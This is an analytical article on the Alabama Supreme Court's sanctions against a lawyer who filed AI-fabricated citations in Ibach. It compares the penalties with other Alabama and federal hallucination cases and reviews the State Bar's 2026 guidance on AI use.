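A harder question is whether Rule 38 allows a court to make the lawyer pay. The sentence McCool quoted specifies who receives the money but not who owes it. Justice Mendheim read the rule as treating the appellant as the offending party, which here would mean Laurie and Mark, but he still supported Hall's payment and cited Rule 38 for it. The court's inherent authority could allow it to make the lawyer pay, and making the clients pay for citations they apparently knew nothing about would have been much worse. But the court never explained its authority to charge the lawyer. It didn't have to, because Hall had offered to pay, but a lawyer who refuses could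 raise the question.

### Double costs for the court

Mendheim's main objection to the penalties was to the double costs. Costs here are what an appellant pays the court for the appeal itself, separate from either side's lawyers' fees. Rule 38 allows double costs "to the appellee," and McCool quoted those words but ordered Hall to pay the court.

Mendheim knew of no Alabama law that authorized such a payment, and he wasn't sure what inherent authority could support it. He would not have ordered it unless the court first amended Rule 38. He also pointed to two provisions on contempt of court. Rule 48 of the appellate rules covers contempt for "willful noncompliance" with a material requirement of those rules, and a state statute lets the court impose a fine of up to $100 for contempt.

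He did not explain why he cited them, but his argument was probably that if the legislature has capped the fine the court can impose for contempt, the court shouldn't be able to collect a larger amount by calling it something else. The opinion gives no figure for Hall's double costs, so it is unknown whether they exceed $100.

No justice answered this objection directly. McCool wrote a separate opinion to respond to Mendheim, but it deals with the tone of the main opinion and the rules on contempt. He came closest when he quoted *Whiting v. City of Athens*, in which a federal appeals court wrote that "courts can and should fine the offending lawyers to reimburse the court," but he used the quotation to show that other judges also complain about the burden of checking false citations. A federal court's view of its own powers doesn't establish what an Alabama court may do under Alabama's rules.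 Double costs are also a strange way to reimburse a court for its time, since the order doesn't tie the amount to the hours the justices and their staff spent.

Mendheim is right about the text of Rule 38. The majority could argue that its inherent authority is broad, and that a court that can bar a lawyer from filing alone might be expected to have the smaller power to charge him for a wasted appeal. But controlling who files papers is part of running a court, and a monetary penalty is closer to punishment, for which a legislature often sets limits. The majority could have avoided the problem by awarding the double costs to Bruce.

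The order also leaves unclear how much Hall owes in double costs. Mendheim noted that an appellant has already paid the costs of the appeal by the time a court finds it frivolous. If Laurie and Mark paid them here, Hall could owe twice that amount on top of their payment, or only enough to bring the total to double. It is also unclear whether the grandchildren would get their money back. McCool specified that the $17,200 included earlier payments, but he gave no such explanation for the costs.

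### A second signature with no end date

Another lawyer must sign anything Hall files in the Alabama Supreme Court, in accordance with Rule 25A, the appellate rule on signatures. Hall can still practice without a second lawyer in trial courts and the state's other appellate courts.

Putting another lawyer's name on the document offers protection because few lawyers would want to share responsibility for Hall's next brief without reading it. McCool did not say that the second lawyer must check every citation or certify having done so, but the requirement should help if that lawyer looks up the cases. A future client may have to pay two lawyers unless Hall finds a colleague willing to do the work for free.

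Two justices were uneasy that the restriction is indefinite. Justice Cook would have set a date or a condition for lifting it, and he suggested that meeting any requirements the State Bar imposes might be enough. He still joined the main opinion because it does not stop Hall from asking the court to end the restriction "at an appropriate time." On a literal reading, the restriction would require a second lawyer to sign even that request.

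Mendheim accepted that the court had the power to restrict Hall's filings, citing a 1975 decision, *Simpson v. Alabama State Bar*, but he thought disciplinary proceedings were a better place to decide whether to limit a lawyer's right to practice. He also suggested amending Rule 25A so that lawyers know in advance what conduct can lead to such a restriction.

McCool did not reply to either of them on this point. Cook's answer is sound but incomplete. A court that imposed a restriction can presumably lift it, but Hall has no way of knowing what he must do first or how long he should wait before asking. A fixed period of two or three years, or a condition like the one Cook proposed, would have protected the court just as well in the meantime.

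### Why intent did not decide the outcome

McCool recorded Hall's claim that he had no ill intent but made no finding about whether it was true. In his view, Hall had wasted other people's time just as much whether or not he meant any harm.

This makes sense for the payment to Bruce. His lawyers had to search for the same nonexistent cases whether Hall invented them, suspected they were false or never checked. Compensation depends on the harm, and McCool had found the appeal frivolous because of how Hall presented it, so he didn't need to decide what Hall was thinking. He also called the general problem of AI-invented citations "attorney negligence," which suggests he didn't consider intent to deceive necessary.

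Under Rule 48, the court would have had to consider whether Hall broke the rules willfully, which could have meant hearing evidence about how he wrote the briefs and what he knew when he filed the reply. The justices relied instead on Rule 38 and the court's inherent authority, which let them act on facts Hall had already admitted.

The argument is weaker for penalties meant to prevent future misconduct. Someone deciding how closely to supervise a lawyer would want to know whether he was careless or dishonest, because a careless lawyer may need only a better routine for checking citations. The court did not decide which was true of Hall, so it had little basis for saying when he could safely file alone again. That may be one reason the restriction has no end date.

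### What remorse and repayment were worth

McCool wrote that Hall appeared to be "very remorseful," judging by his answers at the February hearing and what he did afterwards. He did not say that this had reduced any penalty. Still, it is possible to compare each of Hall's steps with what followed:

- **Hall admitted the misuse and agreed that penalties were appropriate.** The court had no disputed facts to resolve, but it still imposed all four penalties.
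- **He reported himself to the State Bar.** The court referred him anyway.
- **He reimbursed Bruce.** The court adopted the same amount and did not add to it.
- **He asked to withdraw from the case.** The court agreed, which spared him a likely disqualification.

Mendheim gave Hall the most explicit credit. He wrote that, "[t]hankfully," the show-cause proceedings had led Hall to admit that penalties were appropriate and to pay Bruce's fees. But he found it "most troubling" that Hall had "continued the farce" in the reply brief instead of taking responsibility when Bruce's brief exposed the false citations.

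Hall's later remorse probably counted for so little because it came so late. He made his full admission only after the court had checked both briefs and ordered him to appear. If he had withdrawn the false citations after reading Bruce's brief, he would have saved the court most of that work. His earlier apology, in the reply brief, even hurt him, because Cook treated the new false citations that followed it as a reason for a harsher response.

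The court might have gone further without the admissions, perhaps by imposing a larger financial penalty or barring Hall from filing altogether, but nothing in the five opinions confirms this. A lawyer in the same position can't tell from *Ibach* how much an early confession would help, which is unfortunate, because courts have good reason to encourage one.

### Whether the court was judging its own injury

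Mendheim also objected to some of the main opinion's "more aggressive language," such as its complaint about how much of the court's resources Hall had taken up. He warned that this language might give the impression that the court felt seriously disrespected.

He was concerned more about fairness than manners. He cited Rule 70A(f) of Alabama's rules of civil procedure, which applies when someone is accused of contempt for gross disrespect toward a judge or a personal attack on the judge's character. Another judge must normally hear such a case, because the insulted judge may find it hard to be impartial, but there is an exception for direct contempt that requires immediate punishment.

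Justice Sellers shared the concern and went further. He thought the show-cause order, remarks by members of the court at the hearing, and the tone of the opinion might together raise questions about the justices' "future impartiality." He did not quote the remarks or say which future cases he had in mind. He agreed "in large part" with Mendheim but did not say on which points, so it isn't clear whether he too would have dropped the double costs.

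McCool, joined by Chief Justice Stewart, answered that the language was stern but true, and not "combative, hostile, or personal." He argued that it was milder than what many other courts had written. He again cited *Whiting*, in which the judges told two lawyers they had "brought the profession into disrepute" and "sullied the reputation of our bar." He didn't think the court had to ignore the effect on its own work, even though Bruce's side had suffered more.

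He answered that Rule 70A(f), which covers only contempt proceedings, did not apply because *Ibach* was not a contempt case. The word "contempt" does not appear in the main opinion, and the court had ordered Hall to explain why it should not penalize him under Rule 38 and its inherent authority.

That is a convincing reading of the rule. Hall had filed bad briefs, but he had not insulted a judge or anyone else. And because he admitted the central facts, a biased judge could have gotten little wrong except the size and kind of the penalties.

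But calling the proceeding something other than contempt doesn't fully remove the worry behind the rule. The justices found many of the false citations themselves, called Hall before them, described the harm he had done to their court and chose his punishment. Courts often have to act this way when a lawyer misuses their procedures, and sending every such case to other judges would be impractical. Having the same judges fill all these roles is still a reason to keep the penalties within clear legal limits.

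This is why the double costs are the weakest part of the order. They are the only penalty paid to the court, and so the only one that treats it as an injured party in need of compensation. McCool's reply also makes them harder to justify, because if the proceeding was not for contempt, the court can't rely on its statutory power to fine people for contempt and needs another source of authority, which the main opinion doesn't identify.

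### The referral to the State Bar

All the justices who discussed the referral supported it. Mendheim said it was worthwhile even though Hall had already reported himself, because AI misuse is becoming more common and the bar should hear about it from the courts. He encouraged other judges to report lawyers unless the problem was a mistake or oversight that the lawyer satisfactorily explained and promptly corrected. McCool referred only to "possible violations" of the professional conduct rules and did not name any.

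No outcome appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Alabama State Bar minutes of May 1 record public reprimands of two other lawyers and Shaul's remark about the "fine," but no action against Hall. The disciplinary notices in the bar's Spring/Summer 2026 magazine don't name him either, but the latest of them also date from May 1, only a week after the decision, so his absence from them means little.

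The bar has already dealt with one similar case. On March 6, 2026, the Alabama State Bar (2026) publicly reprimanded Matthew Reeves of Huntsville for violating its rules on competence, candor toward a court and misconduct. A federal judge had sanctioned Reeves in July 2025 over false citations from ChatGPT in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a case that McCool cited. The reprimand came a little over seven months after the judge's order. The same interval after the *Ibach* decision would end in early December 2026, so the bar may not have made or published a decision about Hall yet.

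Reeves's reprimand gives some idea of what Hall might face, as do two cases in the magazine in which clients lost the chance to be heard because of their lawyers' failures. One lawyer failed to file appeals properly or on time in three matters, and courts dismissed them. He received a 91-day suspension, which the bar put on hold during two years of probation. The other ignored court orders until a judge permanently dismissed his client's injury suit, and he received a public reprimand. Neither notice mentions false statements to a court.

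These comparisons are rough. The Alabama State Bar warns against them on the page for its online list of past discipline, because the entries omit a lawyer's earlier record and any circumstances that made the penalty heavier or lighter. Hall's remorse and repayment could count for more with the bar than they did with the justices, while his conduct after Bruce's brief could count against him. What he knew when he filed the reply may also matter, since candor toward a court depends partly on whether a lawyer realizes that a statement is false.

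The public may never learn the result. The bar's online list names lawyers who receive public discipline, such as a suspension or a widely published reprimand, but describes private reprimands without naming anyone. The state's standards for disciplining lawyers also allow the disciplinary authorities to keep a probation or an interim suspension private (*Ala. S. Att'y Discip., SECTION II, A, Standard 1.2*). If Hall's name does not appear, the bar may have imposed a private penalty or taken no action, or the case may still be open.

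## How other courts have punished the same conduct

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent case of this kind, lawyers cited seven nonexistent cases in a New York federal court, as Chief Judge Elrod (2026) recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. They defended the cases even after the judge questioned them, and in 2023 he fined them $5,000.

Fines of that size or smaller were common for the next two years. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, Judge Anna Manasco listed fines of $500 to $3,000 for lawyers who had promptly admitted their mistakes. In *Mata* and one other case, where the lawyers had first insisted that the citations were real, the fines ranged from $1,500 to $5,000. The largest sanction on her list was $31,100, which a California judge ordered a plaintiff's law firms to pay toward the other side's fees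 and costs. Manasco decided that a fine and a reprimand were not enough and removed three lawyers from the case before her.

Judge Harold Mooty of her court issued two other orders, in *State National Insurance Company v. Treadwell* (2026) and *Miller v. Regions Bank* (2026). A fourth, in *Rivera v. Triad Properties Corporation* (2026), led to the suspension of a lawyer and the removal of his whole firm. In Alabama's southern federal district, Judge Terry Moorer ordered a lawyer to pay $55,597 in *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026) reproduces that order at length. A list of court orders on AI kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray summarizes two more Alabama cases, *United States v. McGee* and the bankruptcy case *Jackson Hospital Clinic* (2025).

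The table compares these cases with *Ibach*. All are from Alabama except *Fletcher*, which is from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

| Case and date | What the lawyer did | Main penalties | Effect on the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Johnson*, July 2025 | Five false citations in two motions, admitted within days | Three lawyers reprimanded, removed from the case and referred to the bar | New lawyers and a 30-day pause |
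| *McGee*, October 2025 | Nonexistent cases and misattributed quotations in a criminal case | $5,000 fine and a review of his eligibility for court appointments | Asked for a new lawyer despite the delay |
| *Jackson Hospital*, November 2025 | Repeated miscitations, a reused false quotation and a false denial of AI use | Reprimand and loss of permission to appear in the case | Lost that lawyer |
| *Fletcher*, February 2026 | 16 false quotations and five other misstatements, followed by evasive answers | $2,500 | None: her side had already won the appeal |
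| *Treadwell*, March 2026 | Two false quotations, fully admitted | Reprimand | Kept their lawyer |
| *Rivera*, March 2026 | False citations and months of misleading explanations | Three-month suspension, removal of lawyer and firm, $47,056.90 in fees, bar referral | New lawyers, another pause and leave to propose a new complaint |
| *Heimkes*, March 2026 | Nonexistent cases and misstatements, never fully corrected | $55,597 in fees, reprimand and bar referral | None on the ruling, according to the judge |
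| *Ibach*, April 2026 | 35 faulty authorities in two briefs, some after a warning | $17,200 in fees, double costs, a required co-signer, bar referral | Lost the appeal |
| *Miller*, May 2026 | Four false quotations and a deleted ChatGPT account | Six-month suspension, removal from the case, bar referral | A 60-day pause to find a new lawyer |

The table probably makes the typical penalty look harsher than it is, because judges are more likely to write long orders about bad cases and journalists are more likely to report them.

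### Two lawyers before the same judge

Judge Mooty's two orders, issued eight weeks apart, are the best evidence about what makes a penalty severe. Both lawyers had attributed invented quotations to real cases, and Mooty discovered the fabrications himself.

Edward May, who represented two defendants in an insurance case, admitted that he had uploaded source material to ChatGPT, fed the resulting outline into a second program called OpenCase, and repeated the process until he liked the draft. He had not thoroughly checked the quotations. His written explanation was 26 minutes late and misspelled "cause" in its title, and he came to the hearing about ten minutes late. Mooty called his approach "cavalier" but gave him only a public reprimand because he had been apologetic and open about what he did. May also had to send the order to his clients and to the opposing lawyers and judges in all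 his pending cases. Mooty warned him that doing it again could lead to a fine, removal, suspension and a bar referral.

Gregory Harp represented an employee suing a bank. When Mooty asked about four false quotations, Harp first answered that he had not used AI to generate them, and he did not mention ChatGPT. At a hearing on April 20, 2026, he said he had used ChatGPT for a "general search" and offered to look for a log of his conversations. Mooty ordered him to produce it that same day, but three days later Harp deleted his ChatGPT account.

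He also asked for a refund of the unused part of his subscription, which came to $5.27. Without the refund, he would have kept access until April 30, one day after the deadline for handing over the log. Harp then wrote to the court that the account "has been deleted" and that he had tried in good faith to recover it. He did not say that he had deleted it himself until Mooty asked how, when and by whom.

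Mooty penalized the quotations and the cover-up separately. For the quotations, Harp received a public reprimand, as May had. The suspension, the removal from the case and the bar referral were for destroying evidence and misleading the court. The difference between the two lawyers' penalties is therefore almost entirely due to the concealment. Mooty explained that he wanted to punish concealment severely because a lawyer who is caught has no reason to be candid if hiding the truth brings no greater penalty than admitting it.

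This reasoning also limits how harshly a court can punish a lawyer who honestly admits what happened. If every false quotation led to a six-month suspension, a lawyer in Harp's position would have had little to lose by deleting the account, so *Miller* works as a warning partly because *Treadwell* was lenient.

### What a prompt confession is worth

The lawyers in *Johnson* were as candid as May but fared much worse. They were defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against an inmate's lawsuit. Matthew Reeves, a partner at the firm Butler Snow, had asked ChatGPT for cases and added them to two motions. William Cranford, who had drafted the motions, filed them without looking up the added cases. William Lunsford, who led the team, let his name appear on both motions, although he had read only one of them, briefly.

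The inmate's lawyers reported the false citations on May 15, 2025. Manasco ordered an explanation the next day, a Friday, and by Monday the lawyers who had filed them had admitted everything. Their firm reviewed its other filings and paid for a second, independent review.

Manasco wrote that the reviews had reassured her that a suspension was unnecessary, and that she appreciated the lawyers' remorse. But she removed all three from the case because she thought a lawyer who makes false statements in a case should lose the chance to take part in it. She stressed that they had ignored repeated warnings and had ready access to the best research databases.

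Eight months later, May was allowed to stay on his case, so judges of the same court disagree about how much an honest admission should count. May had two false quotations, while the *Johnson* team had five false citations, and Mooty did not mention any firm policy that May had broken. Those differences may partly explain the different results, but a lawyer deciding whether to confess couldn't have predicted either result from the other.

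Manasco also rejected Butler Snow's argument for leniency on the ground that real cases supported the same legal points. She called that "a stroke of pure luck" and said that reducing the sanction for it would tempt lawyers who are already sure of their conclusions to skip the research. Her reasoning is convincing, since those lawyers are the most likely to think that checking is a waste of time.

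The firm had also asked Judge Manasco to consider the bad publicity. She answered that courts don't leave professional discipline to the media. A federal judge in North Carolina took nearly the opposite view when a former federal prosecutor submitted a filing with AI errors. According to Mealey's *Judge Reprimands Former U.S. Attorney For 'Particularly Odious' AI Conduct* (2026), the judge thought the conduct deserved harsh sanctions but settled for a reprimand because the lawyer's reputation was already ruined. Manasco's position is fairer, because publicity depends on how prominent the lawyer is as well as on what he did. Still, her public reprimand, which the three lawyers had to send to all their clients, also works largely through embarrassment.

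Manasco had to rely on her court's inherent authority because Rule 11, the main federal rule on false legal claims, doesn't cover motions about the exchange of evidence. In her court, using that authority requires bad faith or its equivalent. She found that all three lawyers' indifference to the truth went beyond simple recklessness and was "tantamount to bad faith." McCool also relied on inherent authority in *Ibach*, but under Alabama law he saw no need to decide what Hall had intended.

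Manasco was unsure whether the lawyers had violated Alabama's Rule 3.3, which forbids a lawyer to "knowingly" make a false statement of law to a court. She noted that the Alabama Supreme Court had not yet considered the question. The court could have done so in *Ibach*, but McCool did not name any conduct rule that Hall might have broken. The State Bar, however, included a violation of the duty of candor in its March 2026 reprimand of Reeves.

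### When the firm pays

In three of these cases, the judge also had to decide whether to penalize the lawyer's firm. Judge Manasco released Butler Snow without a penalty. The firm had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and required written permission to use it for research.

The firm Gordon Rees was in a similar position in *Jackson Hospital*. One of its lawyers denied using AI in a filing but later admitted that her denial had misled the court, because she knew someone had used it. The firm voluntarily paid more than $55,000 in attorney fees, the ABA Journal reported, and Judge Christopher Hawkins found that it had taken reasonable steps. Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* reports that he reprimanded the lawyer, who had by then left the firm. He also required the firm to certify that it was taking further measures.

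The firm in *Rivera*, Burrill Watkins, paid for its lawyers' ChatGPT accounts. It said it had a policy of checking the output, but the judge found no evidence of any real controls. The firm argued that it had not known what its partner Joshua Watkins was doing, but the judge said that accepting ignorance as an excuse would encourage partners not to look. The judge removed the firm from the case and ordered it to pay $11,453 to one group of defendants by itself and $35,603.90 to another group together with Watkins.

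The three results give firms good reason to set rules before anything goes wrong. It is less clear how much a written policy helps if nobody enforces it. Reeves broke Butler Snow's policy, and nobody at the firm noticed until the other side complained.

### Errors that continue after a warning

Hall's worst decision was to cite more nonexistent cases after Bruce's lawyers had exposed the first ones. Lawyers in several other cases also failed to stop or correct themselves, with very different results.

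Just after midnight on May 3, 2025, Watkins filed a response with false citations in a real-estate dispute. At 4:28 that morning he emailed the court a different version, in which he had removed or changed several of them. His opponents did not complain about the citations until May 16. If he had openly explained what was wrong, this would have been by far the quickest correction of any case in the table.

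Instead, he described the problem as a filing mistake. The replacement still attributed a quotation to the Alabama case *Ex parte Reindel* that does not appear in that case. Over the following months he blamed court staff and opposing lawyers, and one of his later attempts to file a corrected response was addressed to the wrong defendants. He also told the court that he had kept his clients informed, which the judge found was false. By then a state judge had criticized him for a fabricated case in another lawsuit.

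The judge called the three-month suspension "novel" because no appeals court was known to have upheld one for AI-related dishonesty. The suspension may have had little practical effect, because it did not apply to state courts and Watkins had no other cases in that federal district.

In *Heimkes*, Franklin Eaton received two show-cause orders and filed numerous responses but never dealt with all the errors. Moorer recommended that the State Bar find him incompetent to practice law. That recommendation is weak evidence of the usual penalty for false citations, because Moorer called them "just the final straw." Eaton had also failed to request a jury properly and had taken about 12 days to present a case he had expected to take two.

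The $55,597 is easier to compare, because Moorer limited it to the time the defense had spent on Eaton's misstatements of law. The defense lawyers and their staff recorded 218.9 hours, an average of about $254 an hour. Moorer accepted the total as reasonable partly because the court had spent a similar amount of time on the same problem. At that average rate, the $17,200 that Hall paid would cover about 68 hours. *Heimkes* involved several rounds of responses and hearings, while Bruce's lawyers only had to deal with the opening brief, so the gap between the two awards may partly reflect the difference in work.

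*Fletcher* fits least well. The judges listed 21 errors in a reply brief that Heather Hersh filed in the Fifth Circuit. In 2025, a federal judge in another case had found her reckless and warned her that similar conduct would probably cost her money. When the Fifth Circuit asked for an explanation, she said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases." The judges checked the case summaries on the free websites she named and could not find the false quotations. She did not mention AI until they asked about it directly.

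Hersh made many errors, ignored an earlier warning and gave evasive answers, yet she had to pay only $2,500. Elrod wrote that the court would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming, though it could not have reduced a $2,500 sanction by much. Harp made four errors and lost the right to practice in his local federal court for six months.

The number of errors does not predict the penalty well. Among the cases with a definite count, two false quotations led to a reprimand, four false quotations to a suspension, five false citations to removal, and 21 errors to a small fine. Concealment predicts a severe penalty much more consistently, at least in Alabama's federal courts, where both suspended lawyers had misled the judge. *Fletcher* suggests that which court hears the case can matter as much as concealment or the number of errors.

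None of these cases shows what a lawyer would gain by finding the errors himself and reporting them before anyone complained. Elrod wrote that a lawyer who discovers such errors should tell the court immediately and ask to file a corrected brief. Courts have good reason to reward that, but a lawyer who does it may never appear in a sanctions order, so the rewards would be hard to see.

### What happened to the clients

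The federal judges in Alabama took more care than the Alabama Supreme Court to avoid penalizing the client. Manasco let the defendant in *Johnson* file corrected versions of both motions. In *Rivera*, the judge described the clients as "among the victims" and let them propose a new complaint through new lawyers. Moorer could have dismissed *Heimkes* earlier, when Eaton failed to help prepare a required pretrial document, but chose not to punish the clients for it.

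Laurie and Mark had asked for something similar when Drinkard proposed new briefs. The comparison is not exact, because the parties in *Johnson* and *Rivera* still had more papers to file, while in *Ibach* the circuit court had already ruled and the briefing on appeal was over.

*Fletcher* is closer, since it was also an appeal. The Fifth Circuit sent Hersh its show-cause order on December 18, 2025. On January 6, 2026, it ruled for her side anyway and threw out roughly $33,000 in sanctions that a trial judge had imposed on the head of her firm. It decided what to do about her brief only afterwards. The judges thus treated the legal question and the lawyer's misconduct separately.

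Deciding the appeal was easier in *Fletcher* than it would have been in *Ibach*. The Fifth Circuit listed errors only in the reply brief, whereas both of Hall's briefs were unreliable, and McCool thought they gave the court nothing to review. But *Fletcher* shows that a court can find dozens of false lines in a brief and still rule correctly for the party who filed it. Oregon's highest court took the same course as Alabama's when it dismissed a petition in June 2026.

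Clients can suffer even when the judge doesn't punish them. In *McGee*, a court-appointed lawyer used a program called Ghostwriter Legal and cited nonexistent cases in a request to postpone the trial. According to Ropes & Gray, the defendant told the judge that he had lost confidence in the lawyer and wanted a new one, although this would delay his criminal case considerably. In *Rivera*, the judge paused the lawsuit in June 2025 and again almost ten months later so that the clients could find new lawyers.

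In June 2026, Sharion Aycock, a federal judge in Mississippi, disqualified the lawyers for both the plaintiff and the defendant in a dispute over attorney fees because both sides had filed briefs with AI errors, according to *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiff and defense attorneys over AI errors* (Currier, 2026).

### Where *Ibach* falls

Maynard Nexsen grouped *Ibach* with decisions that imposed "heavy sanctions." That description is right for Laurie and Mark, because no other client in the table lost a case or an appeal over a lawyer's false citations. Hall's penalties were about average for this group.

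Hall paid less than Eaton, and less than Watkins and his firm paid together. The court did not suspend him, and he can still file alone in every other court. But the suspensions in *Rivera* and *Miller* end after three and six months, while the requirement that another lawyer sign Hall's filings has no end date. If he often appears before the Alabama Supreme Court, that requirement could be a heavier burden than either suspension.

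He had more faulty authorities than any other lawyer in the table whose errors the judge counted, and he repeated one of the nonexistent cases after a warning. But he admitted the misuse by the time he appeared at the hearing, and nothing in the opinion suggests that he destroyed evidence. In those respects he was much closer to May than to Harp.

The difficulty is the footnote in his reply brief, where he apologized for two misquoted articles but did not mention 13 cases. If he left them out deliberately, it was concealment, and his punishment was light by the standards of *Miller*. If he hadn't checked the rest of Bruce's list, it was more of the carelessness that produced the false citations. McCool declined to make a finding about intent, the fact that would matter most to a judge who reasoned like Mooty.

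### Whether the penalties deter anyone

Manasco's main argument against fines was that they don't work. If fines and public embarrassment deterred lawyers, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite." She wanted a penalty strong enough to make misusing AI unprofitable.

Simple arithmetic supports her concern about small fines. If a lawyer who files unchecked citations has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, a $1,000 fine has an expected cost of $100, which pays for about 24 minutes of work at the average rate in *Heimkes*. Checking a brief properly takes much longer. A $55,597 award has an expected cost of about $5,560, or 22 hours of work, which is probably more than the checking would take.

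The judge in *Rivera* made the related point that fines paid to the court seem to deter less than payments to the other side. This may be mainly because payments to the other side are larger. Fee awards grow with the harm, while most of the fines Manasco listed were round numbers of $3,000 or less. Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Judge Aycock ordered a Mississippi lawyer to pay more than $20,000 and take a course on AI hallucinations. Courts thus still impose monetary penalties, but in amounts well above those in *Mata*.

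Lawyers also care about losing clients, but a client may keep a lawyer despite misconduct. Lunsford's client was in effect the state of Alabama, and a representative of the attorney general told Manasco that Lunsford remained the office's "counsel of choice." Manasco cited this as a reason a fine would have little effect. That helps explain why she chose removal, which the client couldn't undo.

A larger penalty deters only people who know they are taking a risk. The lawyer in *McGee* said he knew that ChatGPT could invent cases but thought Ghostwriter Legal was reliable. Watkins's ChatGPT account had a standing instruction to check any case law against Justia, a free legal website, before using it. It is unclear when he added the instruction, but anyone who relied on it would have believed the program was checking the cases. Lawyers like these may respond better to a warning that they must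 still look up each case themselves, whatever tool or instruction they use.

Reeves is a more worrying example, because he knew the risk and his firm's policy and used the citations anyway. A greater chance of getting caught might deter someone like him more than a heavier penalty would.

### Why the number of cases keeps rising

According to Demir, 1,264 of the 2,203 matters (57%) in Charlotin's database in October were from 2026. The total had grown by 681 since the end of May, or nearly five a day.

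It is tempting to conclude, as Manasco did from a much smaller number, that the penalties have failed. But the count depends on three things at once:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with false citations × share that somebody detects and records

Penalties mainly affect the middle term. The other two have very likely risen, because more people use AI for legal work and judges and opponents now know what to look for. Automatic checkers also make detection easier.

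Suppose, for example, that in one year people file 10,000 documents written with AI, 2% contain false citations, and courts detect a quarter of those. The database gains 50 cases. The next year people file 30,000 such documents, but penalties have frightened them into checking, so only 1% contain false citations, and courts detect half of those. The database gains 150 cases. The count has tripled although the error rate has halved. The true number of bad filings has also risen, from 200 to 300, so judges would be right to feel that the problem was getting worse.

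A second difficulty is that many entries don't involve lawyers. When Elrod checked the database on February 18, 2026, it listed 239 cases of hallucinations by lawyers in the United States. By October it included 939 matters from before 2026, so American lawyers probably account for a minority of the total. Suspension and bar discipline can't deter people who represent themselves, and an American judge's order has little influence on a lawyer abroad.

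The orders in *Rivera* and *Heimkes* came eight months after *Johnson*, but the lawyers in those cases had filed their false citations before it. Watkins filed his in May 2025 and Eaton filed his on July 15, while Manasco issued the *Johnson* order on July 23. The two later cases therefore do not show that removing three lawyers in *Johnson* failed to deter others.

Harp and May could have read about *Johnson* before they filed false quotations in Manasco's own court, Harp in November 2025 and May in March 2026. Their filings show that a severe penalty doesn't stop everyone. How many other lawyers in the district read about *Johnson* and checked their citations is unknown, because a database of failures doesn't include them.

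A better test would measure the rate of false citations directly. Researchers could take random samples of briefs from courts with strict and lenient penalties, before and after a well-known order, and check every citation. They would have to separate briefs by lawyers from those by people representing themselves, and confirm by hand whatever an automatic checker flagged. If false citations fell more in the strict courts, that would be evidence of deterrence.

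The independent review in *Johnson*, which Butler Snow paid for before Manasco ruled, gives an idea of the work involved. Twenty-eight lawyers from another firm, Morgan Lewis, checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings by the team and found no other fabrications. The review covered only one group of lawyers, and it cannot show whether sanctions deter false citations, since all the filings predated the penalty. But it measured how often false citations occurred without waiting for an opponent to complain, which a count of sanctions orders cannot do.

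## Rules and professional guidance on AI-assisted filings

Alabama lawyers had a duty to check their citations long before chatbots existed. Three of the state's Rules of Professional Conduct apply. Rule 1.1 requires competent work, including the preparation a case reasonably needs. Rule 3.1, on meritorious claims, addresses arguments with no basis in law. Rule 3.3, on candor, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court.

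Rule 1.1 fits Hall's briefs best because it doesn't depend on what he knew. A lawyer who cites a case without opening it has not prepared, even if the case turns out to be real. Rule 3.1 fits less well because another lawyer could have used real cases to argue the grandchildren's question about the deadline. Rule 3.3 depends on knowledge, and the court made no finding about what Hall knew. According to Ropes & Gray, the bankruptcy judge in *Jackson Hospital* cited all three rules, along with several federal provisions, when he decided on sanctions over AI-generated citations.

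McCool wrote that "the root of the problem does not lie with AI itself" and blamed lawyers who fail to check its output. He cited a 2024 opinion in which federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom considered how language models might help lawyers and judges with legal interpretation. McCool also acknowledged that generative AI had led to an "outbreak" of bad citations. He is right about who is responsible, but carelessness alone doesn't explain the sudden rise. Before chatbots, a careless lawyer might get a page number wrong or overstate a holding, but inventing 14 cases would have taken real effort.

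Justice Cook wrote in a footnote that someone might argue that a lawyer's failure to use AI, with suitable safeguards, could one day "reflect a lack of competence" under Rule 1.1. He added that the lawyer would still have to verify every case in a filing. The argument may become convincing for checking citations sooner than for drafting, because the best automatic checkers are already good at spotting invented cases.

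### What the State Bar requires and what it recommends

The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use*, also called Formal Opinion 2026-01, came out after *Ibach* and mentions it as a warning. In the bar's view, AI creates no new ethical duties, so the opinion explains how existing ones apply. Most sections describe a duty and then list "Best Practices." This table compares the two for the subjects closest to Hall's case.

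| Subject | Described as a duty | Listed as a best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the tool | Understand what it does and how it can fail | Look up its published accuracy rates before using it |
| Checking the output | Never accept it at face value; review the substance | Verify every AI-generated citation in Westlaw, Lexis or a similar database; compare factual summaries with the source documents; have a second lawyer or senior paralegal review the brief |
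| Keeping records | None | Note the tool, date, task, output and checks |
| Telling the client | No general duty under current Alabama rules | Consider a notice in the engagement letter; answer honestly if asked |
| Telling the court | File accurate papers whether or not the court requires disclosure | Check the court's rules on AI before every filing |

Looking up every citation would have exposed all of Hall's nonexistent cases. The bar lists this step in the right-hand column, where a lawyer could misread it as optional. The mistake would be serious, because the bar also includes the step in the checklist at the end and repeats the American Bar Association's warning that submitting unverified AI work can violate Rules 1.1 and 3.3. The bar could have avoided the ambiguity by stating the step as a duty.

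The bar also never mentions invented quotations, which is a larger gap. Fourteen of Hall's 35 faulty authorities were real cases or articles with false quotations. Someone who looked up *Ex parte Seabol* in Westlaw and found it at the right volume and page could reasonably think he had verified the citation. The general duty to review the substance of AI work would cover the quotation too, but a lawyer working through a checklist may not think to check it.

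The bar also recommends learning to write better prompts, for instance by specifying the state and asking the program for its sources. This may help with a tool that searches real documents, but it offers little protection with a chatbot that doesn't, because the chatbot can invent its sources too.

The advice about records is useful. If Hall had noted which program he used and what he checked, the court could have settled several questions that its opinion leaves open. But the bar also cautions that an opponent may be able to obtain prompts and drafts in a lawsuit, so even an honest lawyer's records may be used against him.

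### The wrong docket number

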